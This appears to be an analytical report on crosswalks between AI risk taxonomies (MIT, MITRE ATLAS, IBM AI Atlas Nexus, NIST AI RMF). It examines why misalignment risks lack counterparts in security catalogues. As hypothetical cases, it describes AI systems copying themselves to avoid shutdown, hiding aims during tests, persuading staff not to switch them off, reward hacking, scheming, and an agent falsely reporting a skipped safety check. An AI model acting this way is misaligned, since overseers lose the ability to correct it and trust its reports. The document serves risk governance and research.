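A crosswalk also depends on which version of the repository it uses, because the paper and the live website differ. In the paper, misaligned behaviour may lead a system to use dangerous capabilities. In the website's version, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, misaligned behaviour may result from using them. The website also swaps two subdomain numbers. Subdomain 4.2 covers cyberattacks and weapons in the paper but fraud and scams on the website, so a crosswalk that stores only the numbers could send a bioweapon risk to the fraud team.

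### What ATLAS lists

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) extends ATT&CK to AI. ATT&CK is MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The basic units of ATLAS are tactics and techniques. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way to achieve it. ATLAS also has case studies and mitigations, which are safeguards against techniques.

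The data file for July 2026 has 16 tactics. Every description opens with the words "The adversary is".

| Tactic | What the adversary is doing |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathering information to plan an attack |
| Resource Development | Obtaining resources, such as accounts and infrastructure |
| AI Model Access | Gaining some level of access to a model |
| Initial Access | Getting into the AI system |
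| Execution | Running malicious code hidden in AI files or software |
| Persistence | Keeping a foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Gaining higher-level permissions |
| Defense Evasion | Avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software |
| Credential Access | Stealing account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Working out what is in the victim's AI environment |
| Lateral Movement | Moving through that environment |
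| Collection | Gathering AI files and related information |
| AI Attack Staging | Tailoring the attack to the target |
| Command and Control | Communicating with compromised AI systems to control them |
| Exfiltration | Stealing AI files or information |
| Impact | Manipulating, disrupting or destroying AI systems and data, or eroding confidence in them |

Of the 16 ATLAS tactics, only AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have no counterpart in ATT&CK. The other 14 are stages of an ordinary intrusion, adapted to AI.

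The techniques in ATLAS describe concrete actions. In "Search Open Technical Databases", for example, an attacker reads a company's research papers to learn which model design it uses, then builds a similar model to practise on. A defender can use this description to decide what the company should stop publishing.

The Impact tactic in ATLAS concerns damage to "your AI systems and data", where "you" are the organisation under attack. One technique within it, External Harms, has sub-techniques for harm to users and to society, but an adversary still causes the harm by abusing access to a system. A chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice because it was poorly trained would cause the same harm without an adversary.

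### What PromptRiskDB links

PromptRiskDB generates its pages automatically from five public datasets: the MIT repository, ATLAS, ATT&CK and two US government lists of software flaws. Each risk from the MIT repository has a page that shows its causal coding and the number of attack techniques and mitigations linked to it.

PromptRiskDB's *Prompt injection* page has plenty of both, but three of its pages from subdomain 7.1 have neither. *Safety* is about deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, self-replication and evasion of shutdown. *Goal-related failures* describes an assistant that chooses whichever plan scores best on a flawed metric. *Technical vulnerabilities (The risk of misalignment)* covers models that pursue objectives other than the intended ones.

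| Record | Subdomain | Who, intent, timing | Techniques | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2.2 | Human, intentional, after deployment | 43 | 30 |
| Safety | 7.1 | AI, other, other | 0 | 0 |
| Goal-related failures | 7.1 | AI, other, before deployment | 0 | 0 |
| The risk of misalignment | 7.1 | AI, other, after deployment | 0 | 0 |

PromptRiskDB builds its pages from "saved connections" between the datasets, but does not explain how it matched a risk to a technique. The record pages list pairs without giving a relation such as "equal" or "broader", a reason for the match or a measure of confidence. A zero is therefore as ambiguous as any other missing row.

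The site connects risks to mitigations indirectly, by linking a risk to techniques and then listing the mitigations for those techniques. The three empty pages carry a note that no defence is available "through the connected attack methods".

This leads to errors in both directions. The 30 mitigations for prompt injection include deepfake detection and the use of several kinds of sensor, neither of which would do much against a malicious sentence in an email that an AI assistant reads. They probably came in through techniques only loosely connected to prompt injection. W3C tried to prevent this sort of compounding error by not chaining close matches.

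The "Safety" record has the opposite problem. Its page shows zero mitigations, although its text recommends human oversight and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The count is zero because mitigations can be linked to the record only through an attack technique. A company that relied on the count would conclude that nothing can be done about evasion of shutdown.

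The most likely explanation for the zeros is that an ATLAS technique requires an attacker and these risks have none. All three records list AI as the cause, while the prompt-injection record lists a human who acts intentionally. The difference may also come from wording. "Prompt injection" is also the name of an ATLAS technique, so a program that compares words would match it easily but would find no technique called "goal-related failures". The "Safety" record has no links even though it mentions malicious people who misuse models. Four pages are too few to separate the two explanations, and three cannot represent the roughly one hundred risks in 7.1. A better test would use records that describe human attackers in different words from those in ATLAS.

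### Could the AI system be the adversary?

A careful human mapper would also struggle with these records. In "Goal-related failures", the assistant's metric gives higher scores for more money, energy or power, and differs from what people want. The fault is in the metric and involves no break-in or tampering, so it is hard to place in ATLAS, which sorts techniques by what an adversary is trying to do.

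One way around this is to treat the AI system itself as the adversary, since the ATLAS tactic descriptions do not require a human one. Some of the behaviour in subdomain 7.1 then resembles ATLAS tactics.

| Behaviour in 7.1 | Nearest tactic | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring money or computing power | Resource Development | Fairly well if the system uses them to attack someone, poorly if it merely hoards them |
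| Copying itself to avoid shutdown | Persistence | Fairly well, since the tactic covers keeping access despite interruptions |
| Hiding its aims during a test | Defense Evasion | Poorly, since a developer's test is not security software |
| Persuading staff not to switch it off | None | The system may need no access beyond a conversation |
| Reward hacking | None | The fault arises in training, and there may be no hidden aim |

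The first three rows would count as "intersects with" at best. These links could still help, because a security team that watches for unauthorised copying will notice it whether the copier is a thief or an agent.

The approach has two weaknesses. Much of ATLAS is about how an outsider gets in, but a company's own agent already has an account and permissions. Also, a defender can lock out a human intruder, but a developer who catches a misaligned model must find out what went wrong in training, and a list of attackers' methods is little help with that. Counting these links as coverage of misalignment would therefore be wrong, even where they cover some of its consequences.

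### Earlier proposals and later changes

Before MIT released its repository, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared three approaches for developers of the most advanced models. A functional approach lists the activities an organisation must carry out, a lifecycle approach assigns activities to the stages of development, and a threat-based approach lists attackers' methods, as ATLAS does. The paper's table gives the main limitation of the threat-based approach as "Exclusively focused on adversarial actors".

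They nevertheless wanted to expand ATLAS, and divided the work into two parts. The first, "effect on model", covered attacks on AI systems. For this part they proposed tactics specific to AI, such as compromising a training pipeline, and more techniques for getting past a model's guardrails. The second, "effect on world", covered the use of AI against other people and systems. They suggested that the owners of these databases consider limiting public access, since a detailed list of attacks might also help attackers.

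This division explains why 7.2 is hard to map onto ATLAS even though malicious people are among its causes. A criminal who uses a model to design a weapon has not necessarily attacked the model. The harm goes from the system to the world, which Khlaaf treats as a matter of safety. An "effect on world" catalogue would cover the criminal's use of the model, but not a misaligned system that designs a weapon unprompted, because both halves of the proposal list the methods of malicious actors.

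Ee and colleagues advised developers to begin with the functional approach, based on NIST's AI RMF. It was the most detailed of the three at the time, and activities such as governance can protect against threats that nobody has listed yet. However, this approach makes it hard to evaluate which threats an organisation has covered.

*Rogue AI*, published by the security company Trend Micro in 2024, divides rogue AI into malicious rogues, which attackers build and deploy; subverted rogues, which attackers turn against their owners; and accidental rogues, which can arise without an attacker. It found that ATLAS did not address rogue AI directly but did include methods of subverting a system, such as prompt injection and model poisoning. The top-ten list for language models from OWASP, a software security non-profit, had no entry for misalignment, although nearly all of its entries had some connection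 with rogue AI.

Security frameworks covered many of the ways an attacker could produce a rogue system, and some of the damage it could do. Accidental cases were harder to cover because, as Trend Micro put it, they often stem from "a weakness" rather than an attack technique or a listed vulnerability. Trend Micro proposed combining the attack context in ATLAS with causal coding like MIT's, so that every incident record would show who caused the incident and whether they meant to, as well as what happened.

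ATLAS has grown a great deal since then. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with 16 companies helped add or update material, including more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now publishes updates monthly, and much of the new work concerns agents. But Cunningham and Dotter describe agents' autonomy as a source of "new opportunities for adversaries". The Lateral Movement tactic, which MITRE added in October 2025, likewise presents agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

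*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft that NIST published in November, also classifies attacks on AI partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Reward hacking has no attacker, so a mapper who tried to enter it there would have to leave all three blank.

*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Incident response suits accidental cases better than a threat catalogue does, because a team can stop a harmful agent without first knowing whether someone made it misbehave. A mapper could therefore link a 7.1 risk to these practices with a "related" match and leave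 the ATLAS column empty.

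## IBM's AI Atlas Nexus, which links several risk taxonomies

IBM's open-source AI Atlas Nexus connects 11 lists of AI risks and related material in a single database. Unlike PromptRiskDB, it labels each link between risks with a relation, such as "exact" or "related". A company that has sorted its AI systems by one list can use the links to find matching risks in the others, along with tests and recommended actions. This works well for common problems like false answers from a chatbot, but IBM's page on misaligned agents names no related risks in other lists.

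### The lists

AI Atlas Nexus, first called Risk Atlas Nexus, grew out of IBM's own taxonomy, the AI Risk Atlas. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) describe both in *AI Risk Atlas*. They wanted to help companies that have already categorised their systems by one taxonomy and would find it hard to adopt another. The March 2025 version of the atlas sorted risks by whether they came from training data, inference (the use of a trained model), output or non-technical matters. By July, Bagehorn and colleagues had added a fifth category for AI agents, which contains 22 of the atlas's 95 risks.

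Five of the lists in the system show how much the entries differ:

| List | What an entry describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | A risk to consider before using AI | Hallucination |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | A domain or subdomain of harm | 7.1, on goal conflict |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | One of 12 risks of AI that generates content | Confabulation |
| OWASP's top ten for language models | A security risk of an application | Sensitive information disclosure |
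| AIR 2024, a taxonomy drawn from regulations and company policies | Something a model should not help with | Malware |

The others include AILuminate, a benchmark for harmful chatbot answers, and the categories that Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian use to filter unsafe content.

The database had 556 risks in November 2025, according to IBM's introductory notebook. The MIT repository alone has far more, but IBM includes only its domains and subdomains, not its individual risks. Linking the alignment concepts within MIT's subdomain 7.1 separately would therefore require new entries.

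### From a table to a graph

To link the taxonomies, IBM first puts them into a common format defined by an ontology, which is a formal description of the kinds of thing a database contains and how they can relate to each other. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) defines a risk as a state of uncertainty associated with an AI system that could cause harm. The ontology also includes actions, automatic detectors, benchmarks and past incidents. Every risk, whether an OWASP security risk or an MIT subdomain, has an identifier, a name, a description and five fields for links, one for each SKOS relation.

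The links start out as rows in SSSOM tables. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* includes this sample row:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| First entry | Violent Crimes |
| Relation | Related match |
| Second entry | Harmful output, from the IBM AI Risk Atlas |
| Justification | Manual curation |
| Author | An email address |
| Date | 31 March 2025 |
| Comment | A sample mapping |

A script then converts the rows into data files for a knowledge graph, a network of items, such as risks and actions, and the links between them. In these files, the record for "Violent Crimes" lists the identifier of "Harmful output" in its field for related matches.

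The risk records in the graph have no fields for a link's justification, author or comment. Someone who looks up a risk can see that it has a "related" link, but must check the original table to learn whether a person or a program proposed the link.

### Who proposes the links

People can write the rows by hand or have software suggest them, an option IBM calls experimental. IBM offers two methods for generating suggestions. One compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find existing risks whose descriptions resemble the new risk's. The other uses a language model to assess whether two risks might be related.

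Both methods spare people from checking every possible pair. But similar descriptions can refer to different things, and a language model can be inconsistent. IBM's example uses a coding model with a setting that adds some randomness, so a second run might suggest different links.

IBM's sample script for mapping a new list in bulk runs both methods and keeps every suggestion from either. A stricter script could keep only the pairs that both methods suggest, but it would miss more true links. IBM's script skips AIR 2024 without explanation.

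A person is then supposed to check the results, a step IBM calls "essential human verification". IBM's *Contributing a taxonomy or CoT templates* puts this step before the conversion into the graph. Neither guide explains how to decide whether a link is correct, when to choose "close" over "related", or whether a second person should check a sample, as NIST recommends, so the quality of the links depends heavily on the reviewer.

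Some links in the graph could have used further review. AILuminate's "Violent Crimes", which covers answers that enable or encourage violence, has a "related" link to OWASP's "Sensitive information disclosure". The two have little in common except that in both, a model provides information it should withhold. Several records also list the same link twice, possibly because both automatic methods suggested the pair and nobody removed the duplicate, or because the tables overlap.

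### Hallucination, confabulation and overreliance

IBM's page for "Hallucination" lists two related risks: "Confabulation" from NIST and "Overreliance" from version 1.1 of OWASP's list.

| Source | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Hallucination | A model generates content that is inaccurate or untruthful with respect to its training data or input |
| NIST | Confabulation | A model confidently states false content, which may mislead or deceive users |
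| OWASP | Overreliance | People or systems trust a model's output without checking it enough |

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for court rulings that support a client's case, and the chatbot invents one. This is a hallucination in IBM's taxonomy and, if the chatbot presents the ruling as real, a confabulation in NIST's. If the lawyer cites the ruling in court without looking it up, that is overreliance in OWASP's. All three entries concern output that may mislead somebody, but the IBM and NIST entries describe what the model does, while the OWASP entry describes what people do with the output.

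Hallucination and overreliance can also occur separately. A careful lawyer would discover that the ruling does not exist, so there would be hallucination without overreliance. Another lawyer might rely too much on a chatbot that accurately repeats an outdated textbook. "Related" is a reasonable label for this link, since one problem often leads to the other. IBM's atlas has a closer match for OWASP's entry in "Over- or under-reliance", although that also covers people who trust a model too little.

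The graph records the link between IBM's "Hallucination" and NIST's "Confabulation" as an exact match. NIST itself notes that people commonly call confabulations "hallucinations", so the two are interchangeable for most searches. The definitions still differ in some cases:

- A model confidently repeats a popular myth that appears throughout its training data. The statement is false, so NIST's definition applies. IBM's may not, because the statement agrees with the training data.
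- A model summarises a report and adds a true fact that the report does not contain. The summary is unfaithful to its input, which IBM's page also treats as hallucination, but NIST's definition requires false content.

A mapper who compared the meanings strictly would therefore choose "intersects with" under NIST's set theory method. IBM does not seem to apply its own definition that strictly. The graph links "Hallucination" to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The benchmark tests whether a model avoids repeating falsehoods it learned from human texts, which is the first case.

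The exact match could also mislead someone looking for deception in the alignment sense. If an agent reports completing a safety check that it knows it skipped, this fits NIST's wording because the agent has confidently stated something false and may deceive users, but it has not made a mistake. Better fact retrieval might reduce the number of invented court rulings without making the agent more honest about its own work.

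### From a risk to an action

Once a risk is linked to one of NIST's 12 risks, the system can suggest actions to address it. IBM took recommended actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile and attached them to the NIST risks. NIST's "Confabulation" has 18 actions, and a company that starts from IBM's "Hallucination" can find all of them because the two risks are linked as an exact match. In November 2025, the graph had 254 actions, some from other sources, and 17 automatic detectors that can run alongside an AI system.

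Many of the actions concern an organisation's procedures. One advises organisations to consider factors such as possible malicious use and new security vulnerabilities when sorting AI systems into risk tiers. This may help a company decide which systems need the most attention, but an engineer would still have to work out which safeguards to install.

IBM's notebook searches for actions linked directly to "Toxic output", a risk that covers hateful, abusive or obscene content, and finds none. It then collects the actions for all the risks linked to "Toxic output", which produces 36 different actions. Two NIST risks with "close" links supply 33 of these, and a risk from the company Credo AI's framework supplies the other three through a "related" link. The code treats both types of link alike, so the final list does not show which actions came through the weaker "related" link.

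A search can also return nothing even though a link exists. The graph includes a tool that determines whether a set of documents contains the answer to a question, and the tool's record lists "Hallucination" as a related risk. But the notebook's search for such tools starting from "Hallucination" finds none.

### Misaligned actions and MIT's 7.1 and 7.2

IBM's closest entry to the alignment concepts is "Misaligned actions", one of two agent risks the atlas lists under value alignment. It covers actions by AI agents that conflict with relevant human values, ethical considerations, guidelines or policies. IBM's white paper *AI agents* (2025) explains that actions deserve separate treatment because agents can act without continuous human oversight and some of their actions cannot be undone.

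IBM's *Misaligned actions risk for AI* (2025) gives five examples of how such actions occur. Only some of them fit the two MIT subdomains on goal conflict (7.1) and dangerous capabilities (7.2):

| IBM's example | Fit with MIT's subdomains |
|---|---|
| Applying learned goals inappropriately in new situations | 7.1, which includes goal misgeneralisation |
| Using an agent for purposes beyond its intended use | Neither, if a person simply chose the wrong use |
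| Selecting resources or tools in a biased way | Neither, unless the bias serves a goal of the agent's own |
| Using deceptive tactics and scheming to achieve a goal | 7.1 as a behaviour, 7.2 as an ability |
| Compromising on the agent's values to work with another agent or tool | 7.1 in part |

MIT's 7.1 also includes seeking power, spreading copies and resisting shutdown, none of which appear in IBM's entry. The two entries therefore intersect, and someone mapping them in IBM's system would probably have to record the relationship as "related".

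Even scheming has a narrower meaning in IBM's entry, where an agent develops the capacity for it "based on the instructions given within a specific context". This fits an agent that lies to achieve a goal its user gave it. It fits less well when an agent acquires a goal in training and hides it from its developers, because that goal didn't come from anyone's instructions.

IBM's page on misaligned actions, last updated in May 2025, lists no related risks from other taxonomies. The records in IBM's notebook link MIT's causal code "AI", for risks that result from an AI system's decision or action, to 17 IBM risks, including hallucination and toxic output. They do not link it to "misaligned actions", although an AI system causes that risk by definition. The code for risks after deployment is linked to 41 IBM risks, but not to misaligned actions.

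No risk from IBM's agent category appears under either code. Most likely, somebody mapped IBM's atlas to MIT's codes before IBM added the agent risks and did not update the mapping afterward. If so, the links are missing because the mapping is old, not because anyone judged that misaligned agents have no counterpart.

MIT's 7.2 also lacks an obvious link to one of NIST's 12 risks, easier access to information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developing weapons is one of the dangerous abilities 7.2 lists. NIST's entry is already linked to two AILuminate categories and two IBM risks. A link from 7.2 would let users reach the 28 actions attached to NIST's entry, though they would need to leave out the actions that apply only to weapons, since 7.2 also covers abilities such as self-proliferation.

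Two other agent risks in IBM's atlas could easily attract the wrong links:

- "AI agents' impact on human agency" warns that control might shift from humans to machines, which sounds like loss of control. But it concerns people's ability to think critically and make their own choices. A person can lose the habit of making decisions while the agent remains easy to switch off.
- "Exploit trust mismatch" involves agents that use tools in unintended ways and gain extra permissions. This resembles misalignment, but here attackers cause it by injecting instructions.

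None of these records connects an alignment entry to a security list. AIR 2024 has security entries, such as "Network intrusion", "Spear phishing" and "Malware", but all their link fields are empty. They would also be poor counterparts for alignment entries, because they concern a model that helps people carry out attacks. "Evasion attack", in which someone slightly alters a model's input to make it give wrong results, is much better connected, as prompt injection is in PromptRiskDB. It links to NIST's broader "Information Security" risk and to MIT's subdomain on security vulnerabilities and attacks.

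### How much a "related" link is worth

Seven of the notebook's records, three from IBM and four from NIST, show roughly how common each relation is. The table counts a repeated link once.

| Record | Exact | Close | Broad | Narrow | Related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM: Evasion attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| IBM: Impact on the environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| IBM: Toxic output | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
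| NIST: Weapons information or capabilities | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NIST: Confabulation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NIST: Dangerous, violent or hateful content | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| NIST: Obscene, degrading or abusive content | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 39 |

"Related" accounts for 39 of the 53 entries, or about three quarters. These seven records are examples rather than a random sample, so the share in the whole graph could be quite different.

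The 39 "related" links also vary widely in meaning. Nine lead to MIT's causal codes, not to another risk. Others connect risks that overlap considerably, such as "Toxic output" and ShieldGemma's "Hate Speech". The record for NIST's "Dangerous, violent or hateful content" lists two counterparts under both "close" and "related". A program that counts any link as coverage would treat all of these links as equally good.

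IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus*, the project's description for programmers, calls the mappings "proposed" and the ontology a starting point for others to extend. Companies can add their own risks, links and actions and contribute them to the public version. Bagehorn and colleagues state that compliance and auditing still require human oversight and manual verification.

Loose links are easiest to justify when someone is looking for ideas. A team planning a medical chatbot loses a minute or so reading about an irrelevant risk, but it might never think of a relevant one that the system failed to show. Vejsbjerg and colleagues designed their online demonstration for this use. A user describes a planned system, a language model suggests risks, and the user reviews them. The demonstration had received over 5,700 visits when they wrote, and informal feedback was positive, which is evidence of interest but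 does not show how many of the links are correct.

An auditor has the opposite problem, because a false link can hide a missing safeguard. For an audit, it would be safer to start with the exact matches, check the close, broad and narrow ones by hand, and treat "related" links only as suggestions for further reading. Users who find a gap can fill it themselves. They could, for example, link "Misaligned actions" to 7.1 as "related" and use the comment field to specify that the overlap includes goal misgeneralisation and scheming but not resistance to shutdown. The comment would stay in the mapping table, but people who look up the risk in the graph would see only "related".

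## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its crosswalks

Many crosswalks start from NIST's AI RMF. IBM took many of the actions it recommends from the framework's companion document, the Generative AI Profile. Under the framework, organisations should be able to switch off an AI system that departs from its intended use. But the framework has no entry for a system with goals of its own, and NIST deleted a mention of mis-specified goals and deceptive behaviour from the Profile before publishing the final version.

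### Four functions and seven characteristics

NIST released the framework in January 2023, after 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. Following it is voluntary. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides the work into four functions. GOVERN applies to the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to one system at a time. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its invoices:

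| Function | Purpose | What the company might do |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | Build a culture of risk management | Decide who approves AI agents and who answers for their mistakes |
| MAP | Understand the context and the risks that come with it | Write down what the agent may pay for and who loses money if it errs |
| MEASURE | Assess, analyse and track the risks | Test the agent on fake invoices and record its errors |
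| MANAGE | Set priorities among the risks and act on them | Cap the agent's payments and switch it off if it exceeds the cap |

The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, such as MANAGE 2.4. A subcategory describes an outcome and leaves the method to the organisation.

NIST also lists seven characteristics that make an AI system trustworthy. The system should be safe, give valid and reliable results, protect privacy, keep harmful bias in check, and withstand both attacks and unexpected events. People should also be able to understand how it reaches its outputs, and those responsible for it should be open about it and answer for it. Alignment is not on the list. NIST does write that responsible practices can help "align the decisions" about designing and using AI with intended aims and values, but this refers to people's decisions, whereas alignment researchers try to align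 the system's behavior.

### The passages nearest to alignment

Several subcategories come close to an alignment concept without naming it:

| Subcategory | What the organisation should have | Nearest concept | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP 3.5 | Documented processes for human oversight | Loss of control | Proof that the overseers can correct the system |
| MEASURE 2.4 | Monitoring of the system's behaviour in use | Deception | A way to catch a system that behaves well only when monitored |
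| MEASURE 2.6 | Evidence that the system is safe and can fail safely | Misalignment | A test of what the system is aiming for |
| MEASURE 3.1 | Regular tracking of unanticipated and emergent risks | Any of them | A list of what to look for |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system | Resistance to shutdown | Protection of the mechanism against the system itself |

MANAGE 2.4 is the closest of these, but it applies only once a system has departed from its intended use, so somebody has to notice the problem first. An agent that pays the same invoice twice would meet this condition, but a scheming agent that behaves well until it has access to a larger account might not meet it until it is too late to prevent the harm.

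Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations document any risks they will not or cannot measure, which helps a little here. A company with no reliable test for scheming could at least record that it has none.

### The twelve risks of the Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) defines 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. A footnote suggests they could be grouped into technical risks, misuse by humans, and risks to society or the wider "ecosystem".

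| Risk | What it covers | Group |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | Confident but false statements | Technical |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime | Technical |
| Data Privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data | All three |
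| Environmental Impacts | Damage from heavy use of computing resources | Ecosystem |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance and overly uniform output | Technical |
| Human-AI Configuration | People trusting a system too much or too little, treating it as human or becoming emotionally entangled with it | Misuse |
| Information Integrity | Misinformation and disinformation | Misuse |
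| Information Security | Easier cyberattacks, and new openings for attacks on AI systems | Misuse |
| Intellectual Property | Copyright infringement and exposure of trade secrets | Ecosystem |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Includes synthetic child abuse images and intimate images made without consent | Misuse |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Outside data, models and software that nobody vetted properly | Technical |

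None of the 12 definitions covers a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. "Information Security" is about AI that makes hacking easier for people, and about attacks on AI systems. An agent that breaks into a server without anyone asking it to would fit this category only loosely.

### What NIST removed from the draft

NIST published a draft of the Profile in April 2024, and NIST (2024) invited comments until June 2. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024) reproduces the draft's list of risks, in which "Human-AI Configuration" was much broader:

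| Part of "Human-AI Configuration" | April draft | July final |
|---|---|---|
| Needless aversion to algorithms | Yes | Yes |
| Automation bias or over-reliance | Yes | Yes |
| Treating AI as human | Yes | Yes |
| Emotional entanglement | Yes | Yes |
| "Misalignment or mis-specification of goals and/or desired outcomes" | Yes | No |
| Deceptive or obfuscating behaviour by AI systems | Yes | No |
| Abuse, misuse and unsafe repurposing by humans | Yes | No, but the introduction to the risks mentions it |

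NIST removed both alignment passages from the definition, and neither appears in the final Profile's longer description of this risk. The deletion may also explain why the footnote lists "Human-AI Configuration" under misuse, which is an odd category for trusting a chatbot too much. The footnote also uses another risk's draft name, "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations", so NIST probably wrote the grouping before it finished editing the entries.

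According to the draft, AI systems might deceive because of their programming or because of "anticipated human validation". The second cause resembles reward hacking by a model that learns to flatter its raters.

Some of the wording on deception moved elsewhere. The draft defined confabulation as confidently stated false content, and the final version adds that it may mislead or deceive users. NIST also gives the example of a language model that falsely claims to be human. The final text still covers deception's effect on users, but not the idea that a system might deceive to gain something.

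The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, had asked for the opposite change. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), submitted on June 1, proposed splitting the "Human-AI Configuration" entry in two. The existing entry would keep aversion, over-reliance, anthropomorphism and emotional entanglement, while a new "Misalignment" entry would cover mis-specified goals, deception, manipulation and power-seeking. MIRI argued that the misalignment risks need their own measurements and safeguards, and that they can arise without any human interaction.

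NIST's final definition of "Human-AI Configuration" contains exactly the items that MIRI wanted to keep there. MIRI wanted to move the other items to a separate category, but NIST never created it, so those items have no entry.

The Profile gives no specific reason for the deletion, but its general rule is to focus on risks for which evidence already existed. This excludes "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems."

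This rule would exclude much of what MIRI feared, such as models that secretly copy themselves to other servers. MIRI conceded that the AI systems of 2024 lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment a serious danger. The rule is a weaker reason for deleting the draft's words. Researchers had already documented sycophancy, in which a model tells users what it expects they want to hear, and MIRI cited this as an existing example of misalignment.

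NIST also kept the entry on weapons, even though the studies it cites found that language models offered minimal help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine provides. The fact that researchers had tested the weapons risk is a weak defense of that choice, because they had also tested for sycophancy.

NIST promised to add risks to the Profile as evidence for them appeared. In October 2026 it helped issue practices for handling rogue AI agents, so it would now be hard to argue that this risk is too speculative to add.

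The framework's structure would not stand in the way. MIRI attached its proposed safeguards to existing subcategories:

- Under MEASURE 1.1, organisations would check whether a system can evade or manipulate tests, and run exercises in which the system itself works against the safety measures.
- Under MEASURE 2.6, they would regularly test its ability to get around those measures.
- Under MANAGE 2.4, they would make sure that they can deactivate a system even if there are strong economic or social incentives not to.

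The last proposal addresses people's reluctance to shut down a system they depend on, which can arise whatever the system's own aims. For example, a company that pays all its suppliers through one agent may leave it running when it is faulty because switching it off would stop every payment.

The deletion removed a match for MIT's subdomain 7.1, on goal conflict. Someone mapping the subdomain to the April draft could have recorded "intersects with" for "Human-AI Configuration". In the final version, the same link would connect the risk of a system pursuing its own goals to the separate risk of a person trusting a chatbot too much.

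### The revision of the framework

NIST is now revising the framework itself. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes above its online summary. None of these topics is related to alignment. NIST still described the revision as in progress on its website in August 2026, and it had not released a new version by early December.

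NIST continues to build on version 1.0. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, which it announced on the project's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

The revision could break existing crosswalks even for categories whose meaning it doesn't change. In version 1.0, category GOVERN 3 concerns workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST deleted it and renumbered the rest, a crosswalk that stored only numbers would point readers to the wrong entries.

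### The crosswalks NIST lists

NIST lists about a dozen crosswalks to the AI RMF. It wrote some itself, and the others come from companies, standards bodies, a university and foreign governments. Listing a crosswalk does not mean that NIST endorses the other document. Staff check submissions against a few conditions, including that the crosswalk reflects the AI RMF accurately, but no condition requires it to reflect the other document accurately.

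Two of the crosswalks concern AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI systems. NIST provided one for the AI RMF in October 2023, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority provided one for the Generative AI Profile in May 2025. The 2025 crosswalk uses a version of the Profile that no longer included the wording on mis-specified goals. Other crosswalks on the list cover guidelines from Japan and South Korea and a framework from BSA, a software trade group.

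Three crosswalks link the AI RMF to international standards on managing AI. INCITS/AI, the AI committee of a US standards body, provided two of them. They differ greatly in detail, which decides whether a reader can find anything about switching a system off:

| Standard | Subject | Provider | NIST entries | Counterpart for deactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management systems for AI | Microsoft | 72 subcategories | Four clauses |
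| ISO/IEC 42005 | Assessing an AI system's impact | INCITS/AI | 19 categories | None |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on AI risk management | INCITS/AI | 4 functions | No separate row |

The ISO/IEC 23894 table on NIST's site links the MANAGE function as a whole to clauses on topics such as implementation, risk treatment and monitoring. Switching off a system is one way to treat a risk, but the table is not detailed enough to show whether the ISO standard mentions it. The table also lists one ISO clause, on communication and consultation, that has no NIST counterpart.

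NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* has a dash instead of a clause for 8 of the 19 AI RMF categories, including all four under MANAGE. This makes sense, because an impact assessment describes what a system might do to people, while MANAGE is about acting on the result. The gap in human oversight is harder to notice. Oversight is part of MAP 3, which is linked to clauses on the system's description, capabilities, purpose and uses, but none of those clauses has oversight in its title.

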